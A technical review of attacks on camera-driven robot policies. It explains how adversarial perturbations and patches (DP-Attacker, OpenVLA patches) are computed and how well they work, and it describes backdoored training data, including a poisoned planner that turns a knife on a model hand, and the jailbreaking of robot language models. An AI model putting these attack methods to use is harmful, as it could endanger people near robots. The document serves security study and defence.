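# Safety and responsibility in deploying robots that can be attacked through their sensors

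## How learned robot controllers use cameras, and where an attacker can interfere

A robot's controller is the program that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. For most of the history of industrial robotics, engineers wrote this program by hand. An arm on a car line repeats fixed movements, and its camera, if it has one, is used only to locate parts. Many newer robots instead use a trained neural network, which roboticists call a policy, to turn camera images directly into movements. A policy lets a robot fold towels or sort screws without anyone having spelled out the movements, but it also makes those movements depend on the camera image. Someone who changes the image can therefore change what the robot does, in some cases without touching the robot or its software. This raises questions of safety, such as how badly the robot can go wrong under attack, and of responsibility,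 such as who has to prevent an attack and who pays if one happens.

### From demonstrations to movements

The usual way to train a policy is behaviour cloning. A person steers the robot through the task many times while a computer records each camera image with the movement the person made at that moment. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, until its output for a recorded image is close to the recorded movement. The network learns to associate pixels with movements, but nothing guarantees that this association holds outside the recorded situations.

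The Swiss company Embodied AI (2026) describes a commercial version in its announcement of the factory robot AIR. A human operator runs each new job from the first shift, the company records every run, and the robot takes over the task "typically within a month". Other AIR robots can then use what that robot has learned, so a weakness in one robot's policy is a weakness in the whole fleet (all robots of one make that share software, servers or a policy).

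Once trained, the policy runs in a loop. The camera takes a picture, the policy computes a short sequence of movements, and the robot carries out only the first few before the camera takes a new picture. This helps the robot recover from mistakes, because if the gripper misses a can, the next picture shows the miss. It also gives an attacker a new chance to interfere each time the camera takes a picture. A few wrong movements can bring the arm into positions that no demonstration covered, where the policy may respond poorly even to a picture the attacker hasn't affected.

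A diffusion policy, one common design, produces movements by removing noise. *Diffusion Policy Attacker* (Chen, Xue and Chen, 2024), the first published attack on such policies, explains the method. Training adds random noise ε_k to a demonstrated sequence of movements τ and teaches the network to predict that noise from the noisy sequence, the noise level k and the camera image I. It does this by minimising the average of ‖ε_θ(τ + ε_k, k, I) − ε_k‖², where ε_θ is the network. In operation, the policy starts with a movement sequence made of pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing some of the predicted noise each time, until a usable sequence remains. The network uses the camera image at every step. Roboticists like the method because it copes with demonstrations that disagree. If some people passed an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the policy can pick one side,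 where a simpler network might average the two and hit the obstacle.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes an instruction in words as well as the camera image. Developers start with a large language model, attach image encoders (networks that translate a picture into a form the language model can process) and train the combination on robot recordings. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenVLA, a model that anyone can download, controls an arm. At each step it outputs seven values: three for moving the hand, three for rotating it and one for opening or closing the gripper. For movement and rotation, the model divides the permitted range into 256 equal bins and picks the likeliest one, much as a language model picks the next word. Neighbouring bins differ by only about 0.007 on the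 output scale, so an attacker achieves almost nothing by pushing the choice into the next bin and has to push it many bins away, over and over.

### What an attacker can change

In the most thorough form of interference, the attacker alters the whole image after the camera takes it and before the policy receives it. This requires access to the software or to the connection between camera and policy. The attacker adds a perturbation, a small calculated change to the pixels. Each pixel's value typically changes by at most 8/255, or 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, and a person looking at the picture doesn't notice the difference.

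A patch changes only a limited part of the camera's view, but the attacker can use any colours there. Pasting the patch in digitally requires the same access to the robot's image data as altering the whole image; researchers often do this because it is quick to test. A printed patch doesn't require that access, because someone can lay it on the table and the camera will capture it with the rest of the scene. However, the printed pattern has to keep working as the distance, angle and light change, and while the robot's arm passes over it.

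An attacker can also disturb the sensor itself, without changing the scene or the software, for instance by shining a strong light or laser into the lens. This can blind the camera or add false shapes to the image, though it gives the attacker much coarser control over individual pixels.

Finding a harmful perturbation is a search, and it runs on the same machinery as training. In training, a computer works out for every parameter whether raising or lowering it would reduce the policy's error, and then nudges all the parameters accordingly. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and does the calculation for the pixels. Would making this pixel slightly brighter push the movements further from the right ones, or would making it darker? The computer moves every pixel one small step in the harmful direction, trims whatever exceeds the limit, and repeats, often some dozens of times. If δ is the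 perturbation, L a quantity that falls as the attack gets better, α the step size and σ the limit, each round is

δ ← clip(δ − α · sign(∇L), −σ, σ)

where ∇L, the gradient, holds the direction for each pixel. Specialists know this as projected gradient descent. One altered pixel hardly matters, but an image has many thousands of them, and the search lines up their small effects so that they add up. Random speckle of the same strength mostly cancels itself out. For patches, Chen and colleagues also shift, rotate, scale and skew the pattern at random during the search, so that it does not depend on one exact viewpoint.

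Researchers usually measure the damage as a drop in the success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes its task. Finding a harmful perturbation shows that the policy is vulnerable, but failing to find one doesn't rule out attacks, because a better search might succeed. Ruling them out requires a certificate, which is a proof, under stated assumptions, that no attack of a given kind can push the policy's output beyond a given bound.

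The search as described needs the policy's parameters. An attacker who has them has white-box access, which is realistic because research groups routinely publish their trained policies. An attacker with black-box access lacks the parameters and can at most submit inputs and see outputs. This attacker can use slow trial and error, or compute the attack on a similar public model and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works on the robot's model.

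Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack only has to make the robot's movements wrong, while a targeted one has to produce movements the attacker chose, such as "always move to left", an example from Chen and colleagues. Targeted attacks are more alarming, but the difference may be smaller than it seems when a robot is holding a knife or a hot pan, because any large unplanned movement can injure someone.

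In an offline attack, the attacker computes one perturbation in advance from recorded images and applies it to every camera image. Printed patches are always offline attacks. In an online attack, the attacker computes a new perturbation for each image while the robot is operating. This perturbation can fit the image exactly, but the attacker must read the live image, finish the calculation before the robot moves on, and write the result back.

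### Reading, altering and commanding

People use the phrase "hacked robot camera" for three different kinds of access. An intruder might be able to read the images, which is a privacy problem. An intruder might be able to alter the images before they reach the policy, which indirectly influences the robot's movements. Or an intruder might be able to command the motors directly, without going through the policy.

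These kinds of access can come separately or together. According to ZME Science's *Cybersecurity Experts Say These Humanoid Robots Secretly Send Data to China*, security researchers reported that the G1 humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree sent camera and microphone data to remote servers, and that a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of Unitree machines gave attackers full control. Some products provide both kinds of access by design. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes how NEO, a home humanoid from the company 1X, lets an employee look through its cameras and steer it remotely through chores it cannot do alone. The owner has to schedule the session and admit the employee, and lights at the robot's ears change colour during the session.

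Whole-image attacks matter most where the attacker can reach the camera or its connection but not the motors, as with a network camera above a workbench or a policy on a remote server to which the robot sends its pictures. Someone with full control of the robot's computer can move the arm directly and has little reason to calculate pixel changes, except perhaps to make sabotage look like an ordinary malfunction. The printed patch requires none of the three kinds of access, so breaches in which strangers looked through home robots' cameras are poor evidence for or against the threat from patches.

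### Poisoned training data and malicious instructions

All the attacks described so far happen while the robot runs, and they don't change the policy. Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker adds altered examples to the training data. The trained policy works normally until the attacker's chosen trigger appears, then responds as the altered examples trained it to. Security researchers call this hidden response a backdoor.

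An attacker who alters even a small part of a policy's training data can make the robot fail when a chosen object comes into view. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) describes an experiment that altered five demonstrations, a tenth of the data, for a policy that moved an arm by camera. The policy completed up to ten runs out of ten without the trigger, but when the trigger, an ordinary workshop object, was in view, the arm dropped a screw while lifting it. To a bystander this would look just like a patch attack, since something in front of the camera sets off the failure. But the object carries no calculated pattern, and the remedy is to control who supplies the training data. That control is loose at present, at least in open-source robotics. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, 2026) reports that a few poisoned samples can plant a trigger word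 that disables a robot, in a community that takes contributed data largely on trust.

*MuTRAP* by Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025), which drew much attention when it was demonstrated at the robotics conference IROS 2026, attacks a robot's language-model planner, not its camera. The team poisoned the planner so that when the letters "CF" followed a request to cut an apple, a wheeled robot turned a plastic knife on a model hand instead. Popular Science describes the demonstration in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*.

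An attacker can also give the robot malicious instructions worded so that the language model's built-in refusals fail, which is known as jailbreaking. The attacker does not change the camera images or the training data, but must be able to give the robot orders.

### How many such robots are in use

The market counts for 2026 include all humanoid robots, whatever software controls them. The research firm IDC put shipments in the first half of the year at about 25,000, more than five times as many as a year earlier, with over 19,000 going to customers in China, according to Webtekno's *İnsansı Robot Sevkiyatında %432'lik Rekor Artış*. Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* reports that another firm, Smart Analytics Global, credits the Chinese maker AgiBot with about 8,400 robots and 44% of the market in the same half-year. Those figures imply a total of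 about 19,000, roughly a quarter below IDC's. Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter, which brought its total for the year past 38,000, according to *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

*The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) cites an October estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that about 20,000 humanoid robots were deployed worldwide in 2025. He estimated that only the low thousands were doing actual work and that customers had bought most of the rest for entertainment. This is one industry insider's guess, but it fits Counterpoint's description of the market. Most of the growth came from parks, shops and reception desks, and AgiBot's deployment at the Chimelong theme parks was on course to reach about 1,000 robots by the end of the year. In retail, Galbot has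 moved a pharmacy project from pilot to daily operation. Counterpoint still classes factory and warehouse use as proof of concept.

Agility Robotics claims more than 65,000 hours of real-world operation for its humanoid Digit, according to *Nvidia-Backed Agility Robotics Goes Public at $2.5B in Humanoid Robot Milestone* (Gonzales, 2026). But by Nexithon Technologies' reading, Agility's stock-market filing lists three robots at its flagship customer and no robot sales in the first half of 2026. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Market Business News) reports BMW's statement that the Figure 02 humanoid moved over 90,000 metal parts in a ten-month pilot in 2025, with added safety barriers around it. It also cites the International Federation of Robotics' total of five million industrial robots in operation, which is not a count of robots with learned controllers.

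Deployment in homes is further behind. Figure reports that its robots completed 56% of household-chore trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, but this was a company test, not a product on sale. 1X is taking orders for NEO and has promised to make its first US deliveries in 2026. PrimeBOT, a Chinese maker, announced production of its 10,000th "personal robot" in November, about five weeks after delivering the first ones. That figure does not show how many are in homes or how many are controlled by a learned camera policy.

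A cautious reading of these counts is that tens of thousands of humanoids left factories in 2026 and perhaps a few thousand do regular work. Some of those working robots move by a policy that depends on their cameras, though none of the counts measures how many. Others play back programmed routines or follow a remote operator. The counts also exclude robot arms with learned controllers but no humanoid body, such as the two-arm factory cell that Embodied AI sells.

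Robot vacuums are far more common in homes than robots with learned controllers, and many have cameras, but most navigate by explicit rules. Their software builds a map, locates the robot on it and plans a route. A neural network may label an obstacle as a shoe or a cable, and an attacker might fool that network, but no network turns the camera image straight into wheel movements. Results from experiments on learned policies therefore do not apply directly to these vacuums. An attacker who breaks in through a vacuum's internet connection may still be able to view its camera feed and control its motors.

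## Altered camera images and patterns on the table: the DP-Attacker experiments

The concern about altered camera images in robots steered by diffusion policies goes back to one set of experiments. Chen and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology released them in May 2024 and presented them that December at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They called their attack programs DP-Attacker and urged researchers to make diffusion policies more robust before they are widely used.

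### Why diffusion policies looked hard to attack

Finding a harmful perturbation is straightforward when a policy runs its network only once per decision. A diffusion policy makes this harder in two ways. It starts from random noise, so the same image can lead to different movements, and a perturbation that spoils one result may not spoil the next. It also runs its network many times per decision, once for each denoising step. *STEP* (2026), a paper about making these policies faster, reports that good movements need nearly 100 denoising steps. An attacker who starts from the finished movements has to work backwards through all of these steps.

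For comparison, Chen and colleagues tried attacking the whole policy directly by minimising −‖π_θ(I + δ) − τ\*‖², where π_θ is the policy, I + δ is the camera image plus the perturbation and τ\* is a movement sequence known to be good. On Lift, a task in which a simulated arm picks up a block, the calculation took about 70 seconds per image, and the robot still succeeded in all 50 trials. Shortening the denoising chain to eight steps reduced the time to about 6.5 seconds, and the robot's success rate fell to 0.90.

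DP-Attacker avoids the chain by attacking the noise prediction at a single step. If the network predicts the noise badly, the policy removes the wrong noise and ends up with the wrong movements. The attacker therefore minimises

L = −E_k ‖ε_θ(τ\* + ε_k, k, I + δ) − ε_k‖²

L is the negative of the quantity that training minimizes, so lowering L increases the network's error. The attacker adds the noise ε_k to the good sequence τ\* and so knows what the network ε_θ should predict at noise level k. E_k is the average over noise levels, which the program approximates by drawing a new level and new noise in every round of the search. The attacker can get τ\* from a recorded demonstration or by running the policy on the unaltered image.

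For a targeted attack, the attacker drops the minus sign and replaces τ\* with the movements they want the robot to make. They then search for a perturbation that makes the network treat these movements as correct, so that the denoising moves towards them.

One denoising step is enough because every step uses the same camera image. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), who introduced these policies in *Diffusion Policy*, explain that the policy processes the image once per decision and reuses the result at each step, which saves a lot of computing. A perturbation that works on average across noise levels therefore disrupts every step. Starting from random noise gives little protection, because the search for the perturbation has already averaged over many random draws.

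On Lift, the untargeted one-step attack took about 1.8 seconds per image and cut the success rate to 0.62. The targeted version, which aims for particular wrong movements rather than any wrong movements, took about 1.3 seconds and cut the success rate to 0.02. It probably worked better because errors in the same direction add up from one decision to the next, while errors in changing directions partly cancel. On some other policies, though, the untargeted version did more damage.

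### What a 3% change to the pixels did

Chen and colleagues attacked policies that Chi and colleagues had trained and published. The policies cover six simulated tasks. In PushT, a rod pushes a T-shaped block onto a marked area. In Can, an arm moves a drinks can from one bin to another, and in Square it fits a square nut over a peg. In Transport, two arms move a hammer from one box to another. In Toolhang, the most delicate task, the arm inserts an L-shaped bar into a base and hangs a tool on the bar's tip.

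Four of the tasks come with two sets of demonstrations, one by skilled operators and one by a mixed group. For each set, Chi and colleagues had trained one policy with a convolutional network (CNN) and one with a transformer, two common network designs, which makes 20 policies in all. Chen and colleagues ran 50 trials per policy and attack. They altered the images from every camera the policy used, changing each pixel value by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. As a control, they added random noise of similar strength.

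The table shows success rates under untargeted attacks for the policies trained on skilled demonstrations. The transformer version comes first and the CNN version second. For PushT, the figure is the share of the marked area that the block covered.

| Task | Unaltered images | Random noise | One fixed perturbation | New perturbation for each decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 0.75 / 0.83 | 0.66 / 0.87 | 0.39 / 0.73 | 0.19 / 0.48 |
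| Lift | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 1.00 |
| Can | 0.92 / 0.98 | 0.88 / 1.00 | 0.10 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 0.02 |
| Square | 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.82 / 0.94 | 0.04 / 0.62 | 0.00 / 0.38 |
| Transport | 0.86 / 0.88 | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.04 |
| Toolhang | 0.86 / 0.80 | 0.82 / 0.72 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

The fixed-perturbation results matter most in practice. On Transport, adding one precalculated pattern to every image cut the transformer version's success rate from 0.86 to 0, while random noise lowered it only to 0.84. The policies tolerate random noise well, so the damage comes from how the pattern was calculated.

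The table also shows that the attacks failed against the CNN version on Lift, which completed all 50 trials under each of them and under the targeted attacks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that CNN versions are harder to attack. They also write that a change of less than 3% can reduce performance from 100% to 0%. This happened in one case in their results, when a targeted attack with new perturbations was used against the transformer version on Lift, trained on the mixed demonstrations.

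If a policy's true success rate is 0.5, 50 trials will show a rate between about 0.36 and 0.64 in 95% of cases. Near 0.9 the margin is about 0.08 either way, and a result of 0 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to 6%. The collapse on Transport is far larger than these margins. The targeted fixed perturbation only lowered the success rate on the CNN version of Square from 0.94 to 0.90, a fall that could easily be due to chance.

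These margins cover only chance variation across the 50 trials. The search for a perturbation also involves chance, and 50 trials with one fixed perturbation don't show how a second search would have turned out. Chen and colleagues give no error bars.

The attack's effect depends heavily on the strength of the perturbation. On the transformer version of Lift, an untargeted attack with a limit of 0.01 had no effect in 50 trials, while a limit of 0.03 reduced the task success rate to 0.68 and a limit of 0.05 reduced it to 0.32.

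### Whether the attacker can keep up with a moving robot

A new perturbation takes 1.3 to 1.8 seconds to calculate. This delay doesn't matter in a simulator, where the world stands still until the next movement arrives, but a real arm keeps moving during the calculation. In Chi and colleagues' experiments with real robots, the policy needed 0.1 seconds to turn an image into movements, on a graphics card from the same generation as the one Chen and colleagues used. The attack is thus 13 to 18 times slower than the policy it has to keep up with.

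An intruder could hold each image back until its perturbation is ready, but the robot would then act on a view more than a second old. Chi and colleagues found in simulation that performance held up with delays of up to four control steps, or 0.4 seconds for a robot that takes ten steps a second. A longer delay might well make the robot fail without any perturbation, so an intruder who can delay the images and only wants failures may not need DP-Attacker.

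Cutting the search short doesn't help the attacker much, because it weakens the attack. On the transformer version of Lift, the robot's success rate was 0.66 with 50 rounds of search, 0.80 with 20 and 0.94 with 10. Faster hardware would help the attacker, and so might starting each search from the previous image's perturbation, since successive images are similar. *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (2026) has since described an interface for hijacking diffusion policies in real time.

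The fixed perturbation avoids this problem because adding a stored pattern to an image takes almost no time. It did nearly as much damage as the slow method on Can, Transport and Toolhang. The intruder still needs a way to alter the camera images, as well as the policy's parameters and some recorded demonstrations to calculate the pattern.

### A calculated patch and a random one

To test patches, Chen and colleagues pasted a square pattern, covering about 4% of the image, into recorded images from the side camera and searched for the colours that most disturbed the noise prediction. The search randomly rotated the pattern by up to 45 degrees, but the published settings keep the scale fixed at 1, so it never tried the pattern at larger or smaller sizes.

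The researchers put the pattern on a thin virtual box, 6 by 6 centimetres, and placed it at random on the virtual table. In the Toolhang task, they kept it at the top left, where the camera could see it. They also tested a patch of random noise as a control, to separate the harm done by the calculated pattern from the harm done by any strange object on the table.

| Task and version | No patch | Random patch | Calculated patch |
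|---|---|---|---|
| Can, CNN | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Can, transformer | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Lift, CNN | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lift, transformer | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Square, CNN | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Square, transformer | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Toolhang, CNN | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Toolhang, transformer | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

For the CNN version on the Can task, the random patch lowered the success rate from 0.98 to 0.90, or from 49 successes to 45, which could easily be chance. The calculated patch lowered it to 0.16. Having any patch in view therefore explains at most 0.08 of the 0.82 drop, and the rest is due to the pattern the attacker calculated.

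The transformer version shows the opposite result on Toolhang. The random patch lowered the success rate from 0.86 to 0.12, and the calculated patch lowered it to 0.02. So 0.74 of the total loss of 0.84, or nearly nine-tenths, needed no attacker. The robot succeeded six times with the random patch and once with the calculated one. If the two patches were equally harmful, a gap at least that large would occur in about one comparison in nine.

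The same subtraction for the other rows shows that the calculated pattern had a clear effect of its own only on Can, in both versions. The evidence is borderline for the transformer version of Square. In the remaining rows, the difference between the two patches is within sampling error, and neither patch had any effect on the CNN version of Lift.

A policy that fails because someone has left an unfamiliar square on the table is unreliable in ordinary use, even if nobody wants to attack it. Developers can address this with ordinary measures, by training the policy on demonstrations with varied clutter on the table and testing it with objects it hasn't seen. Random noise is an unusually garish pattern, and a plain coaster might do less harm, but Chen and colleagues didn't test one.

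Chen and colleagues call these patches physical, but they tested them only in simulation. They acknowledge this in both the May 2024 preprint and the conference version, and add that they developed no defence. The conference version states more clearly what the attacker has (the parameters and the training data). It also adds tests of whether attacks transfer and measurements of how closely a targeted attack can control the movements. With the limit raised to 0.06, the policy's movements on Can came within 5 centimetres of the attacker's target. The project website shows videos of the same six simulated tasks and no real robot.

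These patches may not work as well on many real arms. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Patch* that flat patches work best with a fixed camera, and Chen and colleagues calculated theirs only for the fixed side camera. A camera on the robot's wrist moves with the arm, and a flat pattern looks smaller and distorted from a steep angle. Lee and colleagues instead calculated a pattern for the whole surface of an object, a mustard bottle, and report that it misled a policy with a wrist camera. That policy had learned by trial and error with rewards, not from demonstrations, so the result doesn't carry over directly to diffusion policies.

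### Where the policy gives way

A diffusion policy has two main parts. An image encoder condenses each camera image into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and a denoising network uses this vector, rather than the pixels themselves, to produce movements. Chen and colleagues wanted to know which part the attack disturbs.

They took 1,000 training images and measured how far the feature vector moved when they added random noise and when they added a calculated perturbation. They did this for the CNN version on Can, where the attack works, and on Lift, where it doesn't. On Can, the calculated perturbation moved the vector much further than random noise. They conclude that successful attacks go together with a strongly disturbed encoder, and that the denoising network then goes wrong because it works from a false description of the scene.

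This is a correlation based on one success and one failure, so the evidence is weaker than the heading "What Is Being Attacked Is the Encoder" suggests. A stricter test would feed the disturbed vector to one policy and a clean vector to another while holding everything else constant. Still, the explanation fits the design, because a disturbed vector distorts every denoising step.

The way Chi and colleagues trained the encoder may also play a part. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, from scratch on the demonstrations alone, with 200 in each of the skilled sets for Can, Lift, Square and Toolhang. An encoder trained only on images of one table has had little chance to learn that an extra square on the table is irrelevant. This could explain some of the damage done by the random patch, though no experiment has isolated the effect.

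If the encoder is the weak part, changing how the policy generates movements won't fix the problem, and an attack on one policy should often work on another with a similar encoder. *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* similarly argues that weaknesses in how a policy uses its images can carry over to other robots and other kinds of policy. Chen and colleagues' transfer test is consistent with this. On the Can task, patches calculated for the CNN version reduced the transformer version's success rate from more than 0.9 to 0.54, and patches calculated for the transformer version reduced the CNN version's to 0.42. A fixed perturbation transferred less evenly, with success rates of 0.78 and 0.32 respectively.

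### Are other ways of learning from demonstrations safer?

*How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (Kalra, Patil and colleagues, 2025) examines this question for five behaviour cloning methods, all with a ResNet-18 encoder. The simplest, vanilla behaviour cloning, turns an image directly into a movement. LSTM-GMM adds a memory of earlier images and outputs a weighted set of possible movements. Implicit behaviour cloning (IBC) scores many candidate movements and selects the best. VQ-BET uses a transformer to build movements from a learned set of short segments. The fifth method is the diffusion policy.

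Kalra and colleagues attacked each method on Lift, Can and Square in simulation, using one fixed perturbation per policy and full access to the policy's parameters. They limited the perturbation's size to 0.0625, about twice the limit Chen and colleagues used. They ran 150 trials per result, over three random seeds. The table gives the success rates with and without the attack.

| Method | Lift | Can | Square |
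|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla behaviour cloning | 0.97 → 0.07 | 0.76 → 0.00 | 0.50 → 0.00 |
| LSTM-GMM | 0.95 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.05 | 0.51 → 0.00 |
| IBC | 0.76 → 0.69 | 0.02 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.01 |
| Diffusion policy | 1.00 → 0.47 | 0.97 → 0.00 | 0.96 → 0.01 |
| VQ-BET | 1.00 → 0.41 | 0.97 → 0.01 | 0.59 → 0.02 |

Kalra and colleagues conclude that IBC, diffusion policies and VQ-BET are comparatively robust, but almost all the evidence comes from Lift, the easiest task, where a clumsy movement often still picks up the block. IBC lost the least on Lift, but it could barely do the other two tasks even without an attack, so its success rate on them had little room to fall. On Can and Square, every method that had worked before the attack ended with a success rate of 0.05 or below. The Lift results for the diffusion policy and VQ-BET are also uncertain, with standard deviations of about 0.35 across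 the three seeds.

They explain IBC's result by saying that sampling many candidate movements gives it some redundancy against a fixed perturbation. For diffusion policies, they suggest that the perturbation shifts the whole denoising chain in one direction. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that the chain of steps makes the attacker's calculation harder but doesn't filter out a false image.

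Kalra and colleagues then calculated perturbations on one method and applied them to the others. Perturbations calculated on the diffusion policy transferred best. On Can, they reduced the success rate of vanilla behaviour cloning to 0.01, LSTM-GMM to 0.11 and VQ-BET to 0.50, while random noise of the same strength left all three above 0.7. The diffusion policy resisted perturbations from the other four methods on Square, where its success rate stayed between 0.87 and 0.93. On Can, perturbations from those methods left it anywhere from 0.31 to 0.88.

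According to the paper's summary, transferred attacks cut success by up to 88% on Lift. That figure is for LSTM-GMM, whose success rate fell from 0.95 to 0.11 under a perturbation calculated on IBC. The random-noise control again explains much of the drop, since noise alone lowered the rate to 0.41, almost two-thirds of the loss. No other method on Lift suffered much from a transferred attack, and vanilla behaviour cloning and VQ-BET never fell below 0.93. On Can, random noise explains much less of the loss from transferred attacks.

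Kalra and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method and the network design but has to calculate the perturbation on a separately trained copy. On Can and Square, this attack was almost as effective against diffusion policies as one that used their actual parameters, and the policies' success rates fell to 0.00 and 0.12. On Lift, the success rate stayed at 0.97. Keeping the parameters secret therefore gives a robot only limited protection if its maker uses a published design.

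These conditions favoured transfer. The attacker's policy and the target had the same encoder design and the same two camera views, and Kalra and colleagues calculated the perturbations from demonstrations of the task they attacked. An attacker guessing at a company's private policy would have less information, although *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) reports tests on five robot policies in which patches transferred without access to the target's parameters.

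## A printed patch in front of a general-purpose robot arm

Chen and colleagues tested their patches only in simulation, on policies that had each learned a single task. At the computer-vision conference ICCV in October 2025, Wang and colleagues presented attacks on OpenVLA, which has about seven billion parameters and handles many tasks. They also put a patch in front of a real arm. They report failure rates of up to 100% in simulation and 43% on the real arm.

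### Why a slightly wrong answer changes nothing

OpenVLA's 256 movement bins are entries in a language model's vocabulary. *OpenVLA* (2024) explains that the bins replaced the 256 least-used entries.

The bins evenly divide a range taken from the training recordings. According to *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025), this range runs from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the recorded movements, so that a few extreme recordings don't make the bins coarse. The range also limits the attacker, because a patch can't make the model produce a single step larger than those at the edge of the range. The damage has to come from steps in the wrong direction or from many wrong steps in a row.

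Neighbouring bins are only about 0.007 apart, and *Enhancing Linguistic Generalization of VLA* (2026) even counts any answer within five bins of the correct one as accurate. An attack on an image classifier succeeds once the label changes from "cat" to "dog", but an attack that makes OpenVLA choose a neighbouring bin barely changes how the arm moves.

### Three ways to make the movement wrong

Wang and colleagues designed three attacks that account for the size and direction of the error. The largest-deviation attack takes the correct value from a recording and finds the end of the range farthest from it, which is −1 if the correct value is 0.2. The search then adjusts the patch's colours to bring the model's output as close to that end as possible.

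The likeliest bin is a poor guide for this search, because it stays the same until another bin overtakes it. The attack therefore uses the average of all bins, weighted by their probabilities, which shifts a little with every change to the patch. The attacker minimises

L = E Σ_i (Σ_b p_ib · v_b − a_i)²

where p_ib is the probability the model gives to bin b for control number i, v_b is that bin's value, a_i is the farthest end of the range, and E is the average over the recorded images.

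The wrong-direction attack targets only the three numbers that move the hand through space. These numbers form an arrow, and the attack is designed to turn it away from the correct arrow, ideally until it points the opposite way, while also increasing the distance between the two arrows.

In the chosen-movement attack, the attacker picks a bin and searches for a patch that makes the model choose that bin for every image. In their main test, Wang and colleagues picked zero, which means no movement along the attacked axis.

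For comparison, they also adapted an ordinary attack on image classifiers. It lowers the probability of the correct bin, regardless of which bin replaces it. All four attacks need white-box access.

### Results in simulation

The simulated tests used LIBERO, a benchmark with four groups of ten household-style tasks, such as turning on a stove or putting a book into a desk organiser. Wang and colleagues ran each task 50 times, or 500 trials per group, and for each group used a version of OpenVLA with extra training for those tasks.

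The researchers pasted the patch, which covered 5% of the image, at a fixed place where it hid neither the robot nor the objects, and they didn't rotate or distort it during the tests. This setup is easier for the attacker than the test by Chen and colleagues, who placed their patch at random positions on the virtual table.

Wang and colleagues calculated one set of patches on the LIBERO version of OpenVLA for long tasks, using simulated recordings. They calculated another set on the original OpenVLA, using BridgeData V2, a collection of about 60,000 recordings from real robots. They label the second set "physical", but the table's results for both sets come from the simulator. The table shows failure rates averaged over the four groups.

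| Patch | Calculated from simulated recordings | Calculated from real-robot recordings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Random noise | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| Largest deviation, three movement axes | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong direction | 89.7% | 70.7% |
| Chosen movement, three movement axes held at zero | 100% | 86.6% |

The robot failed in almost a quarter of trials without any patch, so the largest rise in failures is 76.5 percentage points. The random patch accounts for only 4.8 of those points, so nearly all the harm came from the calculated pattern. A strange square in view disrupted OpenVLA much less than it disrupted some of the diffusion policies. The one partial exception is tasks about spatial relations, where the random patch raised failures from 15.3% to 28.8%.

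The ordinary classifier attack was almost as harmful as the new attacks when the patch came from simulated recordings, with a failure rate of 99.5%. The new attacks had a larger advantage when the patch came from real-robot recordings. On the tasks that test handling of different objects, the ordinary attack on the three movement axes had a failure rate of 56.4%, compared with 100% for the largest-deviation attack.

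The right-hand column is also more worrying for robot makers, because a company that uses OpenVLA would normally train it further for its own tasks. A patch calculated on the public original still stopped all four further-trained versions, so extra training doesn't remove the weakness.

The patches had much less effect on LLaRA, another vision-language-action model. Across four levels of difficulty, the largest rises in its failure rate were between 6 and 15 percentage points. There was no random patch for comparison, so it is unclear how much of that came from the calculated pattern. Later patches, such as those in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) and *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), are meant to work with less knowledge of the model or the task.

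The chosen-movement attack also shows that some movements matter more than others. When the patch from simulated recordings held the hand's forward-and-back movement at zero, the robot failed in 99.5% of trials. When it held one of the hand's rotations at zero, the robot failed in 67.6%, because some tasks, such as picking up a bowl, don't require that rotation.

### What the 43% on the real arm means

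For the physical test, Wang and colleagues used a UR10e, an industrial arm from Universal Robots, with one fixed webcam. The tasks were to put a carrot on a plate, put corn on a plate, put a carrot into a bowl and turn a pot upright. They ran 100 trials with a patch from the largest-deviation attack and reported an average failure rate of 43%.

In simulation, the patch made the robot fail every task it would normally complete. On the real arm, it caused at most about 43% of such tasks to fail. That figure is an upper limit because Wang and colleagues counted only tasks that the robot could do without the patch, and the true effect is smaller if the arm sometimes drops a carrot without any attack. This seems likely, since the model failed almost a quarter of the simulated trials without the patch. Wang and colleagues report no real-arm trials with a random patch, so it is also unknown how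 many failures any colourful square would have caused. With 43 failures in 100 trials, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way.

Several differences between the tests could explain why the real patch had less effect. In the simulator, the model received exactly the colours that the search had calculated, at the same pixels in every image. On a real table, the lighting, the camera and the viewing angle change the pattern, and randomly rotating and skewing the patch during the search can't account for all of these changes. Wang and colleagues also didn't adapt the patch to their own laboratory. An attacker who could photograph the workplace first might do better, but the study didn't test this.

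The experiment shows that a patch can work outside a simulator, even when the attacker has no access to the robot's image data. We can't infer from it how often a patch would work in another room or with a camera on the robot's wrist.

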